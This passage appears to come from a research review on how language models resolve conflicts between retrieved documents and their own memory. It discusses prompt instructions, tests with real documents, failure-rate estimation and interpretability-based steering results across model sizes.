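The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without any document, so they often had no correct memory to override. This makes the first column look more alarming than it should. But this lack of knowledge can't explain the effect of the instruction, since both conditions used the same questions and false sentences.

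For Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, a one-sentence instruction moved the rate by 88 to 94 points. Few of the internal interventions had nearly as large an effect, although the comparison is across different models and prompts. But whoever writes the instruction has to know which source to trust, which is also the weakness of a fixed push. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check claims against their own knowledge when a source is unverified, but this has not been tested against deliberate attacks.

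### Real documents

Most experiments on knowledge conflicts use text that researchers wrote or altered to create the conflict. Lovisa Hagström and colleagues reported in 2025 that findings from such text don't reliably carry over to systems that retrieve real documents. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of their results, confident wording makes models follow a text more in controlled tests but has almost no relationship with how much they use real documents. The authority directions found by Shih and colleagues may therefore not carry over to real documents either, since they come from contrasts between words like "definitely" and "rumor".

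The newer methods haven't closed this gap. Tests of CK-PLUG's automatic mode used passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and tests of SPARK used news articles and search snippets, but Li and colleagues leave noisier real-world retrieval to future work. They also list partial evidence as an open problem. Such evidence is probably common in practice, since a document may answer half of a question or give a figure for the wrong year.

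To estimate a system's failure rate, a developer would have to test it on the documents it uses. If 1% of answers failed, the developer would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 random tests. So even 300 successes in a row would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and only for documents like those tested.

### Accurate signals that don't produce corrections

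Selective methods need an internal signal that leads to a better answer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a case where such a signal mostly didn't improve answers, though the task was medical triage rather than a conflict between text and memory. Language models read 400 patient messages and case descriptions and had to identify the 144 that described a hazard. Qwen2.5-7B identified 65 of them, even though a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

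They then tried to use such signals to correct the missed cases. The first row is for Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through thousands of labeled medical concepts, and covers only the cases that physicians wrote. The other rows are for Qwen.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing labeled concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
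| Activation patching along a direction | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing random concepts in Steerling corrected 26 hazards, more than changing the relevant concepts did. The best result on Qwen left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues conclude that steering internal representations may have fundamental limits as a way to correct errors.

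The experiment can be read less pessimistically. Physicians wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of these described hazards, compared with 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A probe that recognized only which half a case came from would already reach an AUROC of about 0.83, so 0.982 may overstate how much the model encodes about hazards. Some of the interventions were also weak. The sparse autoencoder was trained on only about 63,000 tokens, and editing its features changed no outcomes. The steering vector worked best at the highest strength tested, so a higher one might have corrected more.

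*TASK Memory* offers the best opposing evidence, because an internal signal led to large and repeatable corrections. Two differences may explain this. Zhao and colleagues trained their vectors to change the answer, while Basu and colleagues subtracted averages. In the memory tests, the right answer was also already in a note in the prompt, so the vector only had to make the model use it. Without the note, the model with the same vectors gave the note's answer for 1.7% of questions, no more than the unmodified model did.

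Accurate conflict detection can also be useful without steering. When a probe detects a conflict, a system could show the user both answers or send the case to a person or a second model. But the result then depends on the detector, and detectors that read attention and activations have often been only moderately accurate on new models or tasks.

### Model sizes and access

The evidence for selective control comes from fairly small models. SPARK's tests used models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, CK-PLUG's and ProbeRAG's used models with about 7 to 8 billion, and *TASK Memory* used models with 8 to 27 billion. *Three Regimes* used much larger models but measured only their replies. So no study here connects the internal mechanisms of the largest commercial models to how they choose between text and memory.

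Size alone doesn't determine how much a model gains. On CounterFact, the chosen vectors raised the combined score by 43.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 20.0 for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters). The similarly sized Qwen3-14B gained only 2.2 because it already used its notes well. If newer models follow relevant text well by default, they may gain less from being pushed toward it and more from help with false or irrelevant text.

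Outside researchers need open weights for all of these methods except CK-PLUG, which needs only token probabilities with and without the text. A company that runs a closed model could use any of them internally, but the papers describe research tests, not products.
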